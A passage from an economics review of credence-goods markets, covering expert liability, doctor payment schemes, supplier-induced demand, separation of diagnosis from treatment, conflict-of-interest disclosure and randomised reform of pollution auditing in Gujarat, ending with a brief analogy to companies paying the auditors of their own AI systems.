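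This mixture of attitudes can explain why the market with verifiability did worse than predicted and the market with no rule did better. With verifiability, the theory predicts perfect service at equal mark-ups, so a kind expert cannot improve on the prediction, but an envious or spiteful one can easily make service worse. With no rule, the theory predicts the worst possible service, so spiteful experts cannot lower it further, while kind ones can improve it. In the baseline with no rule, 27% of experts gave the appropriate treatment in all 16 rounds.

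Liability works whatever the expert's attitude. An expert who is liable for the result cannot undertreat, and if he wants to take more of the buyer's money, billing for treatment he didn't provide costs him less than providing needless treatment. Equal mark-ups only remove the reason to cheat, so their effect depends on what experts do when they have no financial reason to prefer one treatment over another.

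Envy may not matter this much in a garage. The students knew exactly what each buyer stood to gain, whereas a mechanic seldom knows what a working car is worth to its owner. But habit, caution or a wish to keep the workshop busy could have the same effect, because any of them can decide which repair a mechanic chooses when both pay equally well.

Kerschbamer and colleagues conclude that employers and clients should select experts for their attitude to clients as well as their training. They suggest that a record of volunteer work could signal this attitude, because volunteering takes less effort for considerate people. But if volunteering began to help people get jobs, selfish applicants would have a reason to do it too.

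Hilger (2016), in *Why Don't People Trust Experts?*, offers a different explanation for the failure of verifiability, one that does not depend on attitudes. He drops the assumption that buyers know what each treatment costs the expert. Suppose that a small repair costs two garages 2 each, while a large repair costs the first garage 6 and the second, which has better equipment, 5. The first garage earns the same mark-up on both repairs if it charges 3 for the small one and 7 for the large one. The second does so at 3 and 6. If the second garage charges 3 and 7 instead, buyers can't distinguish it from the first, but it earns 2 on a large repair and only 1 on a small one, so it will recommend the large repair to everyone. Hilger shows that when buyers don't know experts' costs, some mistreatment is unavoidable in a wide range of markets.

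Hilger's argument cannot explain the laboratory results, because the experimenters read all the costs aloud before play began. It may well matter more in real markets, where few customers know a garage's costs. The two explanations can therefore both be true, and they call for different remedies. Publishing experts' costs would help with the problem Hilger describes, but not with an expert who resents his customer's good fortune.

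Hidden costs can also weaken liability. *Expert Costs and the Role of Verifiability* (Li and Ouyang, 2016) models experts whose costs may be high or low and a buyer who can refuse their offers. Under liability, in the equilibrium best for experts, they are honest only because the buyer refuses many expensive repairs. If a small problem would cost her 2 and a large one 10, she accepts only one expensive offer in five, and most large problems stay unsolved. Adding verifiability raises total welfare in this model because the buyer accepts more of the repairs she needs, though it sometimes leads to overtreatment. In the laboratory, where buyers knew the costs and could not refuse, adding verifiability to liability brought no such gain.

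### Guarantees outside the laboratory

Liability worked so well in the experiment partly because the software did not let an expert choose the cheap treatment for a large problem. A real guarantee relies on the threat of a penalty after a failure, and this threat can be weak. At a price of 5, an expert saves 4 by giving the cheap treatment to a buyer with a large problem. If only one failure in five leads to a successful claim, the claim has to cost him at least 20, four times the price, to remove the gain from cheating.

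Buyers often notice a failure that they cannot prove. A patient knows whether she is still in pain, but, as Dulleck and colleagues point out, she can hardly prove it to a court. An expert who knows this risks little by promising pain relief. A guarantee that a car will start protects the buyer better, because anyone can check whether it does.

Even a proven failure may not be the expert's fault. Balafoutas and Kerschbamer note that many diseases have no sufficient treatment and that success often depends partly on chance. If a doctor has to pay whenever a patient fails to recover, he pays for bad luck as well as bad work and has a reason to avoid the sickest patients. If he pays only when he was careless, somebody has to judge whether the treatment was appropriate, which the patient could not do.

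A leaking car may also run well when the owner collects it but show the same fault a few weeks later, so the guarantee has to last longer than that. But the longer it lasts, the more likely the car is to break down for some other reason, leaving the mechanic and the owner to argue about the cause. A long guarantee also gives the owner less reason to look after the car, since the garage will pay for some of the results of her neglect. The mechanic then has a hidden-effort problem too, because he cannot watch her drive.

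The customer may also claim that a successful repair failed. Balafoutas and Kerschbamer describe a model by Bester and Dahm (2018) in which only the customer can tell whether the cheap treatment worked. If she reports a failure, the expert has to provide the expensive treatment for free. This works perfectly as long as she pays one fixed price and does not mind waiting. She gains nothing from a false report, because she pays the same either way and a second repair does not improve a car that already runs. The expert bears the full cost of a wrong choice, so he has good reason to diagnose carefully.

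The arrangement works less well when delay harms the customer. A free second repair does not compensate a car's owner for another week without it. Because the owner bears that loss, the mechanic has too little reason to spend time on the diagnosis. For a patient whose disease gets worse in the meantime, the promise of a free second treatment may be worth very little.

Making an expert pay for the harm from a failed treatment, as well as for the second treatment, can lead him to overtreat. One example is defensive medicine, which is care that a doctor orders mainly to protect himself against a lawsuit. Suppose the cheap treatment costs a doctor 2 and the expensive one costs him 6. He is paid the same fee whatever he does, and he is 90% sure that a patient has the small problem. If he tries the cheap treatment first and has to provide the expensive one free when it fails, his expected cost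 is 2 plus a tenth of 6, or 2.6, which is well below the 6 he would spend by starting with the expensive one. But if a failure also brings a lawsuit that costs him 50, his expected cost of starting with the cheap treatment rises to 7.6, and he will give every such patient the expensive one.

If a failed treatment really does the patient harm worth 50, the expensive treatment is the right choice for her too. It is wasteful when a lawsuit would harm the doctor more than the failure harms the patient, for example because it also damages his reputation. The patient cannot easily tell which case she is in, since the doctor can describe the treatment as careful medicine in both.

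Dulleck and colleagues use this argument to explain why overtreatment seems to be a major problem in medicine when it was rare in their experiment. Their experts always knew the right treatment, whereas doctors have to act on uncertain diagnoses and can be sued by their patients. They also give two other reasons. Doctors often cannot set their own fees, and the fees they receive may reward the more expensive procedure, as they do for Caesarean deliveries in some countries. Insurers also pay most of the bills, so patients have less reason to object. A high rate of treatment alone is therefore not evidence of defensive medicine. A change in malpractice law that left fees and insurance unchanged would be a better test, if researchers measured both how much treatment doctors gave and how their patients fared.

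## Choosing how to pay the expert

Patients can rarely hold a doctor to a guarantee, and they can't tell from an itemised bill whether they needed the treatment. Whoever pays the doctor can still influence him through the terms of payment. Most of the evidence on such terms comes from medicine.

There are four common schemes, and each requires the payer to observe something different. Fee-for-service pays the doctor for each service, so she has to be able to observe that the service took place. Capitation pays him a fixed sum for each patient, whatever he provides, so she has to be able to observe that the patient is on his list. A salary pays him for his time, so she has to be able to observe that he is at work. Pay-for-performance adds a bonus when a measured result or activity reaches a target, so she has to be able to observe that he has met the target. She never has to know what the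 patient needed, which makes the schemes practical but also means that each can reward the wrong treatment.

### One patient under four schemes

Suppose a patient with high blood pressure could see her doctor up to five times a year. The first visit is worth 100 to her, the second 70, the third 40, the fourth 10 and the fifth nothing. Each visit costs 30 in staff and supplies, so three visits are best, because the fourth would cost more than it is worth. Her insurance pays, so she accepts however many visits the doctor suggests. He has to see her at least once. He bears the cost of the visits, except under the salary, where his employer does. Under every scheme in the table, he earns 60 if he provides three visits.

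| Scheme | Terms | Doctor earns from 1 / 2 / 3 / 4 / 5 visits | What pays him best |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fee-for-service | 50 per visit | 20 / 40 / 60 / 80 / 100 | Five visits |
| Capitation | 150 per year | 120 / 90 / 60 / 30 / 0 | One visit |
| Salary | 60, whatever he does | 60 / 60 / 60 / 60 / 60 | No difference |
| Pay-for-performance | 100 per year, plus 50 for recording her blood pressure on two visits | 70 / 90 / 60 / 30 / 0 | Two visits |

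Three visits produce a benefit of 210 at a cost of 90, a net gain of 120. The net gain is only 70 with five visits, as under fee-for-service, or with one, as under capitation, so both payment methods waste 50 in this example. But the losses fall on different people. Under fee-for-service, the patient gets all the useful care and the insurer pays 250 instead of 150. Under capitation, the insurer doesn't overpay, but the patient loses care worth 110 to her.

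The bonus does better than either, with a net gain of 110, because the target happens to cover the two most valuable visits. The doctor still has no financial reason to offer the third, in which he might have asked about side effects. Under the salary, he gains nothing financially from either error. The outcome then depends on his attitude, as it does with equal mark-ups, and a doctor who finds visits tiring may offer too few.

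Capitation also gives the doctor a reason to avoid sick patients, since a patient who needs six visits costs him 180 and brings in only 150. A payer could prevent this by combining the schemes, for example by paying 60 a year plus 30 a visit. The doctor would then earn 60 after costs however often he saw the patient. But the payer has to know what a visit costs. If it really costs 25, the doctor earns an extra 5 on every visit, and five visits pay him best again.

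So far, the doctor has cared only about money. Suppose instead that he values a benefit to his patient half as much as the same amount of money for himself. Under capitation, he will now provide the second visit, which costs him 30 and is worth 35 to him, but not the third, which is worth 20 to him. Under fee-for-service, he will still provide all five, because the last two do her no harm and he earns 20 from each. If the fifth visit included a procedure that harmed her by 50, he would count that as a loss of 25 and stop at four. His concern for her protects her from harm and from some undertreatment, but not from useless visits that do her no harm.

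Hennig-Schmidt and colleagues (2011) tested the two main schemes in the laboratory. Medical students decided how many services to give to imaginary patients, and the monetary value of the benefit to those patients was donated to treat real ones. The students provided too much under fee-for-service and too little under capitation, so patients with large needs did better under fee-for-service and patients with small needs did better under capitation. But the students also gave up some of their earnings to help patients. Brosig-Koch and colleagues (2016) made the same comparison with practising doctors, medical students and other students, and all three groups responded to the schemes in the same directions.

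Pay may also weaken the doctor's wish to serve the patient, an effect economists call crowding out. Green (2014) found evidence of this in a laboratory comparison of payment schemes. In the example, the doctor cared equally about his patient under every scheme. If a capitation contract led him to value the patient's benefit at 40% of his own money instead of 50%, the second visit would be worth 28 to him, which is less than it costs, so he would drop it. A payer who assumes that a bonus adds to the doctor's existing motives may therefore get less than she expects.

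### Why treatment rises with the number of doctors

In the example, the patient accepts every visit because she relies on her doctor to tell her what she needs. When an expert's advice creates extra demand for a service he sells, that extra demand is called supplier-induced demand. Johnson and Rehavi (2015), in *Physicians Treating Physicians*, trace the idea to a 1974 work by Evans and adopt McGuire's strict definition, under which a doctor induces demand only if he acts against his own view of the patient's interests. A doctor who sincerely overrates an operation is therefore not inducing demand, even if he recommends it to everyone.

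Early studies found more surgery in places with more doctors. Doctors with too few patients may have talked them into operations, but there are also innocent explanations. Surgeons may settle where many people are old or ill. Patients wait and travel less where there are more surgeons, so some will have operations they wanted anyway. Patients from elsewhere may also come to a city with many surgeons, which raises its count of operations.

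Economists tried to deal with the first explanation by using two-stage least squares. They predicted the number of doctors in an area from features that attract doctors but should not affect patients' need for care, then checked whether treatment rose with the predicted number. Dranove and Wehner (1994), in *Physician-Induced Demand for Childbirths*, applied the method to births, where doctors can have at most a trivial influence on demand. The method still appeared to show that obstetricians induce people to have babies. Dranove and Wehner blamed the choice of predictors and the failure to allow properly for patients who travel outside their area for care. After this, researchers largely stopped relying on such comparisons and instead looked for sudden changes in doctors' incomes or fees that were unrelated to patients' health.

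Even these changes are hard to interpret, because a fee cut has two opposite effects. If the fee in the example fell from 50 to 40, the doctor would earn 10 per visit instead of 20, so he would have less reason to offer one. But he would also be poorer, and might offer more visits to make up the loss. The second effect should be stronger when the payer provides much of a doctor's income, according to *Lower Medicaid Fees Lead to Fewer Cesarean Births*, a summary by the American research organisation NBER. People have taken both responses as signs of induced demand. But Johnson and Rehavi point out that treatment can also rise with fees when patients are fully informed. A doctor who earns more per visit may be willing to work longer hours.

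### What doctors did when Medicare changed its fees

Medicare, the American public insurance programme for the elderly, sets its fees by formula. It gives each service points for the resources it requires, multiplies the points by a national rate, and adjusts the result for local costs. In 1997, it merged the 210 areas it used for this adjustment into 89. Wisconsin, for instance, went from eight areas to one, so fees changed in parts of the state for reasons unrelated to residents' health.

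Clemens and Gottlieb (2014), in *Do Physicians' Financial Incentives Affect Medical Treatment and Patient Health?*, used claims from a 5% sample of patients between 1993 and 2005 to see how doctors responded to the changes in fees. Fees mostly rose in the countryside and fell in cities, so Clemens and Gottlieb compared similar places with each other. For example, they could use rural Minnesota, which had been part of a single statewide area all along, to estimate what would have happened in rural Wisconsin without the merger. Before 1997, care had not been growing faster in the places where fees later rose.

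A 2% increase in fees led to about 3% more care for each patient in the long run. This estimate is only marginally significant, but the estimate for the third and fourth years is larger and more statistically significant. The response may be this large partly because the doctor's own work makes up about 40% of the cost of a typical service. If other costs stay the same, a 1% increase in fees raises the pay for that work by about 2.5%.

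Doctors provided about as many services as before, to no more patients, but the average service became more intensive. Elective care, such as cataract operations, made up a third of all care but about two thirds of the increase. Cancer treatment and dialysis hardly changed. Patients with back pain had more office visits and physiotherapy, but Clemens and Gottlieb found no clear change in spinal surgery, which carries serious risks. This is roughly how the doctor in the example behaved when he cared about his patient, though the estimates for surgery are too imprecise to rule out a change.

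The extra care could still have been worth having. Clemens and Gottlieb checked this using data on about 800,000 heart patients, who have much to gain from treatment. When fees rose by 1%, these patients received about 0.9% more care. Their risk of dying within four years seemed to fall by 0.06 percentage points, but the estimate is too imprecise to distinguish from no change. Slightly more of them went to hospital with a heart attack. Claims do not record whether patients could see better or walk without pain, which is often the purpose of elective care.

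The experiment therefore shows that doctors respond to fees, but not that they acted against their patients' interests. It also doesn't settle whether total care increased, because the data on privately insured patients were too imprecise to show whether doctors had taken time from them. It does count against the federal budget's assumption that doctors would make up for 30% to 50% of a fee cut by providing more services, since lower fees led to less care in this case.

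Doctors also seem to respond to how much they earn from one treatment compared with another. Coey (2015), in *Physicians’ financial incentives and treatment choices in heart attack management*, compared private insurance plans that pay different amounts for the same services. Invasive treatments made up a larger share of treatments in plans that paid more for them, even after he allowed for detailed differences in diagnosis and provider. He had to assume that patients in different plans did not differ in ways the claims did not record, whereas the Medicare merger changed fees for people already living in an area.

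### Caesareans and obstetricians' incomes

Obstetricians can influence how a woman gives birth but have little influence over whether she does, so they have less work when the birth rate falls. They usually receive a few hundred dollars more for a caesarean than for a vaginal delivery, although a caesarean takes less time on average. Gruber and Owings (1996) studied the decline in American fertility in the 1970s and, according to Johnson and Rehavi's summary, found that a 5% fall in obstetricians' incomes raised the caesarean rate by one percentage point.

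A fall in births, unlike a change in fees, does not change the extra profit on a caesarean, so this rise looks more like doctors making up lost income. But women who had fewer children may also have been more likely to ask for a caesarean, which would have raised the rate without any persuasion by doctors. And when fertility fell by another 10% between 1989 and 1996, caesareans became less common. One possible reason is the growth of managed care, which removed much of the financial advantage of a caesarean.

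Studies of caesarean fees have mostly found small effects. Gruber, Kim and Mayzlin (1999) compared states with different fees under Medicaid, the programme for people on low incomes, and estimated that the caesarean rate rises by 3.9% for each additional $100, as NBER reports. But *Physician Financial Incentives and Cesarean Delivery* repeated the analysis with the same data and found about a quarter of that effect. Much of the original result came from trends that coincided with the fee changes, and the first analysis had accidentally left out some births. In the new estimate, the caesarean rate rises by about one percentage point for each additional $1,000 in current dollars, so the usual difference in fees would account for about half a percentage point.

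A private plan provided a more direct test when it began to pay doctors the same for caesarean and vaginal deliveries, which changed their relative price by 21%. *Equalizing Physician Fees had Little Effect on Cesarean Rates* (1996) covered 11,767 deliveries in the year before and the year after. The caesarean rate fell by 0.7%, which could easily be chance, and the fall apparently occurred because doctors with few patients in the plan left.

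### Whether knowledge protects doctors who become patients

Johnson and Rehavi tested for induced demand in another way, by comparing mothers who were doctors with other highly educated mothers. In their model, the obstetrician earns more from a caesarean but is worse off if a woman recognises that his advice is bad and is dissatisfied. He does not know which women will recognise bad advice, so he has to guess from what he can observe about them.

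Suppose that need for a caesarean runs from 0 to 100 and that the operation is right for everyone above 50. Let p be the chance that the patient is informed and π the obstetrician's extra profit from a caesarean. If her dissatisfaction grows in step with the size of his mistake, he will recommend a caesarean whenever her need exceeds

50 − (1 − p)π / 2p.

If a caesarean earns the doctor an extra profit of 10 and the patient has a one in ten chance of being informed, the cut-off is 5, so the doctor recommends surgery to nearly everyone. The cut-off rises to 45 when the chance is one in two, and to almost 49 when it is four in five. If a caesarean instead costs the doctor 10, the cut-off for a patient with a one in two chance of being informed becomes 55, and some women who need the operation will not get it.

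Johnson and Rehavi used birth records from California and Texas, which together have almost a quarter of American births. Mothers who were doctors were 7% to 8% less likely to have a caesarean, and those in the most relevant specialties had the lowest rate. The doctors attempted labour as often as other mothers did. The difference came from caesareans performed after labour had begun, when an ordinary patient cannot get a second opinion. The doctors' choice of hospital or obstetrician explained only about a fifth of the difference. They and their babies also had fewer health problems, so they do not seem to have missed caesareans they needed.

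In California, 15% of births take place in hospitals owned by a health insurer. Almost all the doctors there receive a salary, and medical groups that stay under budget can earn more, so a caesarean brings no financial advantage. Mothers who were not doctors had fewer caesareans in these hospitals than elsewhere, while mothers who were doctors had the same risk-adjusted rate in both. Reasons a doctor might have for avoiding surgery herself, such as disliking risk or wanting to return to work sooner, would not explain why only the other mothers' treatment varied with the hospital's financial incentives.

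The difference between hospitals was large, although changes in the obstetrician's fee alone seem to have had little effect. Hospitals owned by an insurer bear the cost of a caesarean, whereas other hospitals charge about $6,000 more for one than for a vaginal delivery. Insurer-owned hospitals may also attract doctors who prefer to wait. Johnson and Rehavi's comparison supports the view that the whole financial setting matters, but it does not isolate the effect of the obstetrician's pay.

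Knowledge seems to help much less in ordinary care. *Is Great Information Good Enough?* (Frakes, Gruber and Jena, 2019) uses ten years of claims from the American military health system to compare the care doctors receive as patients with the care of similar patients who are not doctors. It covers services with clear guidelines, both valuable ones that patients should get and wasteful ones they should avoid. The doctors' care followed the guidelines only slightly more often, and not for every service. Frakes and colleagues suggest that even well-informed patients may generally defer to the doctor who treats them, as The Hospitalist reports.

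Johnson and Rehavi asked whether a patient's medical knowledge counteracts a financial incentive, while Frakes and colleagues asked whether it brings treatment closer to the guidelines. A patient who is a doctor may resist unnecessary surgery and still forget a recommended test or accept a pointless one. Her obstetrician also has a reason to be careful, since he probably knows her profession and can expect her to question his advice. In general care, the treating doctor may not know that a recommendation is wrong, or may gain nothing from it, in which case there is no deliberate bad advice for the patient's knowledge to deter.

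### Scanners in the doctor's office

A doctor's financial interest can also change when he buys equipment. Baker (2010), in *Acquisition of MRI equipment by doctors drives up imaging use and spending*, followed the patients of orthopaedists and neurologists who began to bill for MRI scans between 1999 and 2005. After orthopaedists began billing, the number of scans within thirty days of a first visit rose by about 38%, and spending on other care for their patients also rose.

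Doctors who like scans may be more likely to buy a scanner, and the buyers did order more scans than other doctors even before they bought one. But the two groups had followed similar trends until then. Baker told HealthExec, a trade publication, that orthopaedists who bought a scanner had been ordering about 20 more scans per 1,000 episodes of care than those who did not. The difference jumped to about 45 in the first quarter after the buyers began billing for scans. Among neurologists, it rose by about 60, to nearly 140. The higher rates lasted in both specialties.

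The sudden jump makes a gradual change in patients an unlikely explanation. It does not prove that profit was the reason, because a scanner down the corridor is also more convenient for the patient. However, buying a scanner greatly changes the doctor's incentives, because each additional scan then costs him little and he keeps most of the fee.

Clemens and Gottlieb found a related pattern after the Medicare merger. Doctors other than radiologists performed only 13% of MRI scans but accounted for most of the increase where fees rose. Among back-pain patients, the total number of scans hardly changed, but non-radiologists performed more of them. Some of the apparent increase in scanning by doctors who own their machines may therefore be work taken from other providers.

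### Overtreatment out of kindness

Doctors can also overtreat patients without earning anything from it. A salaried doctor who wants the best for the woman with high blood pressure will offer her a fourth visit if her insurer pays, because it is worth 10 to her and costs her nothing. If she had to pay the cost of 30 herself, he would stop at three. Lagarde and Blaauw (2022) call this generosity at the insurer's expense "benevolent provider moral hazard" in the title of their study of doctors in South Africa.

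Chinese doctors in Lu's experiment showed no sign of such kindness, since insurance made a difference only when the doctor expected a share of the drug sales. Crea and colleagues (2019) reported no evidence of moral hazard among altruistic doctors in Finland's national prescription data.

Neither result rules out kindness as a motive in other places or for other treatments, and kindness needs a different remedy from profit. Changing how the doctor is paid can remove a profit motive, but a kind doctor on a salary would still offer the fourth visit. He would have a reason to stop only if the patient paid part of the cost or he cared about the insurer's money as well as her health.

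## Separating the diagnosis from the sale of the treatment

Separation means that one party diagnoses and another provides the treatment. Darby and Karni discussed it in 1973. An adviser who sells nothing has no reason to recommend more than the customer needs. For example, an orthopaedist who owns a scanner earns money from every scan he orders, while one who sends his patients elsewhere does not. The customer only has to be sure that the adviser gets no share of the sale. She doesn't have to know what the treatments cost or whether the one she got was necessary.

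But an adviser with nothing to sell also has less reason to be careful. A mechanic who guarantees his repairs loses money if his diagnosis is wrong, whereas an adviser on a flat fee earns the same whether he inspects the car thoroughly or just glances under the bonnet. Separation also duplicates work if the mechanic doing the repair has to examine the car again.

With the standard model's numbers, a mechanic who gives every customer the expensive treatment produces an average combined gain of 4 for himself and the customer, while honest service produces 6. An honest separate adviser is therefore worth having only if he adds less than 2 to the cost. If the adviser recommends the cheap treatment to everyone without looking, the gain falls to 3, which is less than overtreatment produces.

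The extra cost of separation depends on economies of scope, the savings from having one party do two related jobs. Balafoutas and Kerschbamer expect separation to work well for drugs, where these savings are small because a pharmacist can fill a prescription without examining the patient. In car repair and surgery the savings are large, and separation probably just replaces one kind of waste with another. A mechanic may have to take much of the engine apart to find a fault, and a second mechanic would have to take it apart again to make the repair.

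Separation also works better when the adviser can describe the treatment precisely enough for someone else to carry it out. A prescription does this by naming the drug and the dose, but an instruction to find the leak and stop it leaves the diagnosis to the person who sells the repair, so the customer has the same problem as before.

Afendulis and Kessler (2007) found that having the same doctor diagnose and treat American heart patients sometimes improved their health. One plausible reason is that doctors who perform a procedure know more about which patients it helps.

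### Paying the adviser for a correct diagnosis

Instead of a flat fee, a separate adviser can receive payments that reward him for getting the diagnosis right. Bester and Dahm (2015) design such payments in *Credence Goods, Costly Diagnosis, and Subjective Evaluation*, the draft of their 2018 article. As with their guarantee, only the customer knows whether the cheap treatment worked, and she gets the expensive treatment free if she reports a failure.

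Suppose again that a solution is worth 10, that the treatments cost 2 and 6, and that large and small problems are equally likely. A careful diagnosis now costs the expert 1 and is always right, though Bester and Dahm also allow for honest mistakes. If the cheap treatment fails, the customer has to wait, and all later values and costs count for half, so the solution is then worth 5 to her and the expensive treatment costs 3.

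A single expert would not make the diagnosis here. If a failed treatment cost the customer less than a successful one, she would report a failure every time, so the only penalty she can impose on the expert is the second treatment, which costs him 3. Even under the best contract, he will therefore diagnose the problem only if doing so costs him less than 0.75. Yet knowing the problem in advance is worth 2 to the two of them together.

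When one expert gives the advice and another provides the treatment, the customer can take money from the adviser after a failure and pay it to the treatment provider instead of keeping it herself.

| What happens | Adviser gets | Treatment provider gets | Customer pays |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expensive treatment | 4 | 6 | 10 |
| Cheap treatment works | 8 | 2 | 10 |
| Cheap treatment fails, expensive one follows | 0 | 10 | 10 |

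The customer pays 10 whatever she reports, so she gains nothing by lying. The adviser gets the value of the solution minus the cost of the treatment he recommended. He earns 4 if he always recommends the expensive treatment. He also earns 4 on average if he always recommends the cheap one, since half of his customers will report a failure. If he makes the diagnosis and recommends the treatment it supports, he earns 8 for a small problem and 4 for a large one. After paying 1 for the diagnosis, he keeps 5 on average, which is more than he earns by always recommending the same treatment.

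At these payments the customer keeps nothing. She could pay the adviser 3 less in every case without changing which choice is best for him. But he would then have to pay her 3 after each failure, which an adviser with no savings could not do.

The last row shows a weakness in the scheme. The provider breaks even unless the cheap treatment fails, in which case he gets 10 for work that costs him 5. Bester and Dahm can ignore this because the contract obliges him to carry out the treatment the adviser chose. But a real mechanic who could botch a gasket unnoticed would have a reason to do so.

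Bester and Dahm also assume that the two experts cannot make side payments, but with these numbers they would want to. If the customer has a large problem and the adviser wrongly recommends the cheap treatment, the adviser loses 4 and the provider gains 5. The provider could therefore pay the adviser 4.5 to make the wrong recommendation, and both would be better off at the customer's expense.

In medicine, the more familiar worry is that specialists will pay general practitioners for referrals. *Referrals in Healthcare Markets* warns that a general practitioner who is paid enough per referral may refer every patient. All major Western health systems prohibit such payments, although some theorists have argued that the payments make referrals more efficient. A ban helps only if someone can detect the payments, which is harder than checking that two businesses have different owners.

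### A laboratory test of free advice

*Separation of prescription and treatment in health care markets* (Greiner, Zhang and Tang, 2017) tested a simpler form of separation, with no reward for a correct diagnosis. Participants played doctors and patients. At first, the doctor who recommended a treatment also provided it and was paid for it. In another version of the market, one doctor had to diagnose and prescribe for free, and a different doctor provided the treatment.

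According to Balafoutas and Kerschbamer's summary, overtreatment fell by 26% and prices also fell, but undertreatment rose by 19%. Market efficiency improved by only 5%, which could easily be due to chance. Like experts who charge equal mark-ups, the prescribing doctors earned the same whatever they recommended, and some recommended too little.

Greiner and colleagues then let both doctors set prices for their services, and efficiency fell. Each doctor chose his price without regard to the other's, and the total often exceeded what the patient could expect to gain. For example, if care is worth 10 to a patient, and one doctor charges 4 for the diagnosis and another charges 7 for the treatment, the total is 11 and she will stay at home. A buyer who separates the roles may therefore also have to control the total price.

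### Doctors who sell what they prescribe

Drugs should be the easiest case for separating diagnosis from sale, but doctors in several Asian countries have traditionally sold the drugs they prescribe. Iizuka (2007) found that prescriptions in Japan responded to the mark-ups on the drugs. This shows that profit influences the choice of drug, but not that patients got the wrong one.

Lu's audit in China comes closer to a test of separation. Insurance made prescriptions more expensive only if the doctor expected a share of the money. Patients who said they would buy the drugs elsewhere had in effect separated the diagnosis from the sale themselves, as an ordinary patient can if there is another pharmacy nearby. But Lu compared the cost of prescriptions, so the result doesn't show whether the cheaper ones were also better medicine.

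Governments have tried to stop all doctors and hospitals from profiting from the drugs they prescribe. Taiwan and South Korea separated prescribing from dispensing by law, but this may achieve little where a clinic can run its own pharmacy next door. China instead abolished the 15% mark-up that public hospitals had earned on drugs, a reform that Gong, Xiang and colleagues (2026) use in *The VIP Effect in Medicine* to study how doctors respond to money. Patients can still collect their drugs where they see the doctor, but a hospital that loses the mark-up may try to recover the income from tests or procedures that still make a profit. Gong and colleagues also point out that the harm from such incentives may fall mostly on patients without medical knowledge or connections, if doctors spare the others.

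American law restricts a related practice, in which doctors refer Medicare or Medicaid patients to facilities they have a financial interest in. One of the exceptions covers an expensive form of radiation therapy for prostate cancer. Bester and Dahm cite a 2013 US Government Accountability Office report on providers who began referring patients to their own radiation services. These providers had referred 37% of their prostate cancer patients for this therapy before the change and referred 56% after it, although cheaper and equally appropriate treatments were available. As with the doctors who bought MRI scanners, convenience may explain part of the rise.

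Separating diagnosis from sale does not prevent overtreatment that patients ask for. In *The Contribution of Patients and Providers to the Overuse of Prescription Drugs*, Lopez, Sautmann and Schaner (2018) studied a discount on malaria treatment in Mali, telling some patients about it directly and letting doctors decide whether to tell others. Telling patients directly raised the use of malaria drugs by 11%, mostly among those least likely to have malaria. The researchers found no evidence that doctors used their superior knowledge to sell stronger treatments or raise revenue, so barring these doctors from selling drugs would probably have changed little.

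### Telling the customer about the conflict

Separation disrupts a trade, so lawmakers often settle for requiring advisers to disclose their financial interest to customers. A customer can then discount the advice, but she has to know by how much. A patient who learns that her doctor owns the scanner still does not know whether she needs a scan.

Cain and colleagues (2005) tested the disclosure of conflicts of interest in an experiment that Deck and Tracy describe and build on in *Keeping a Clean Reputation*. Participants guessed the value of a jar of coins with an adviser's help, and earned more the closer they came. Advisers with a conflict of interest earned more the higher the guess. They exaggerated when the guessers didn't know about the conflict, and exaggerated much more when the guessers had been told. The guessers allowed for some exaggeration, but far too little, so disclosure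 left them worse off. Suppose a jar holds $18 and the adviser says $20. If the guesser accepts that figure, she is $2 too high. If disclosure leads him to say $25 instead and she takes off $3, she is $4 too high.

Cain and colleagues suggest that disclosure gives advisers a moral licence. Advisers may feel that a customer who has been warned is responsible for looking after herself.

These advisers had no reputation to lose, so Deck and Tracy ran an experiment in which clients rated advisers with stars. Each client chose between two jars and picked an adviser partly by the stars that earlier clients had given him. An adviser earned 75 cents for each client who picked him and another 50 cents if that client chose jar A. The advisers' estimates systematically favoured jar A only when clients were told about the 50 cents, and those clients did not fully correct for the bias.

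The experiment had only 72 participants, half of them advisers, so a few unusual advisers could have affected the result. The clients also learned exactly what their chosen jar was worth and roughly what the other one held, which is more than most patients learn about the treatment they didn't get. The advisers' good conduct without disclosure may therefore not carry over to medicine. The damage from disclosure is more worrying because it appeared in both experiments.

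Evidence from real doctors is mixed. Deck and Tracy cite Rose and colleagues (2019), who found that disclosure made patients more aware of their doctors' financial ties but did not change patients' trust or how likely they were to keep their appointments. Guo and Sriram (2017) report that a disclosure law in Massachusetts reduced prescriptions of three kinds of drugs. Prescriptions fell for both branded and generic versions, which would be odd if the law worked only by weakening the influence of companies that promote expensive brands. After a federal law of 2012, average payments from drug companies hardly changed, but the companies paid more money to fewer doctors.

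### Who pays the checker

A checker who sells no treatment can still have a conflict of interest if he depends on the business he checks. In the Indian state of Gujarat, industrial plants with high pollution potential must submit a yearly report by an outside auditor, whom the plant chooses and pays. An auditing firm may work for the same plant for at most three years in a row, and auditors who file inaccurate reports can lose their certification. But plants paid about 24,000 rupees for an audit, while a proper one cost roughly 40,000 at a typical textile plant, so many auditors evidently did not take all the measurements.

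In *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013) worked with the state's pollution regulator to change these incentives. They randomly assigned about half of 473 plants to a new system for two years, while the others went on hiring their own auditors. Under the new system, the researchers assigned auditors to plants at random and paid them 45,000 rupees per audit from a common fund, whatever they reported. Engineers from independent colleges repeated a random 20% of the readings without warning, usually within a couple of weeks. In the second year, pay also depended on how closely an auditor's readings matched the engineers'. The most accurate half of the auditors got 52,500 rupees per audit, the next quarter 40,000 and the least accurate quarter 35,000.

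Duflo and colleagues also had engineers re-check some plants under the old system, without telling the auditors and without consequences for them. For particles in smoke, the auditors had reported only 7% of readings above the legal limit, while the engineers found 59%. The auditors mostly reported narrow passes, with 73% of their readings between three quarters of the limit and the limit itself, compared with 19% of the engineers'. Across all pollutants, 29% of audit readings falsely showed a plant within the limit.

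The new system reduced such false passes by about 80%, though auditors still reported suspiciously many readings just below the limit. Plants also cut their pollution by 0.21 standard deviations. The cuts came mostly from the dirtiest plants, which had the most to fear because the regulator keeps its harshest penalties for large violations.

Some auditing firms worked under both systems in the same year, and they reported higher pollution at plants under the new system than at plants under the old one. The improvement therefore did not come from replacing dishonest auditors with honest ones. A company that hired and paid the auditors of its own AI systems would give them the same reason to be lenient that these firms had under the old system.

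Duflo and colleagues introduced the changes as a package, so the experiment cannot show how much each contributed. The higher fee probably did little by itself. They estimate that doing the work properly cost an auditor about 26,000 rupees more than filing a report without measurements, while the average payment rose by only 21,000. An auditor could also have kept the increase and carried on as before. A comparison outside the randomised design suggests that the accuracy bonus improved reporting further. But reports had already become more truthful in the first year, when there was no bonus and the regulator had announced no penalty for inaccuracy.

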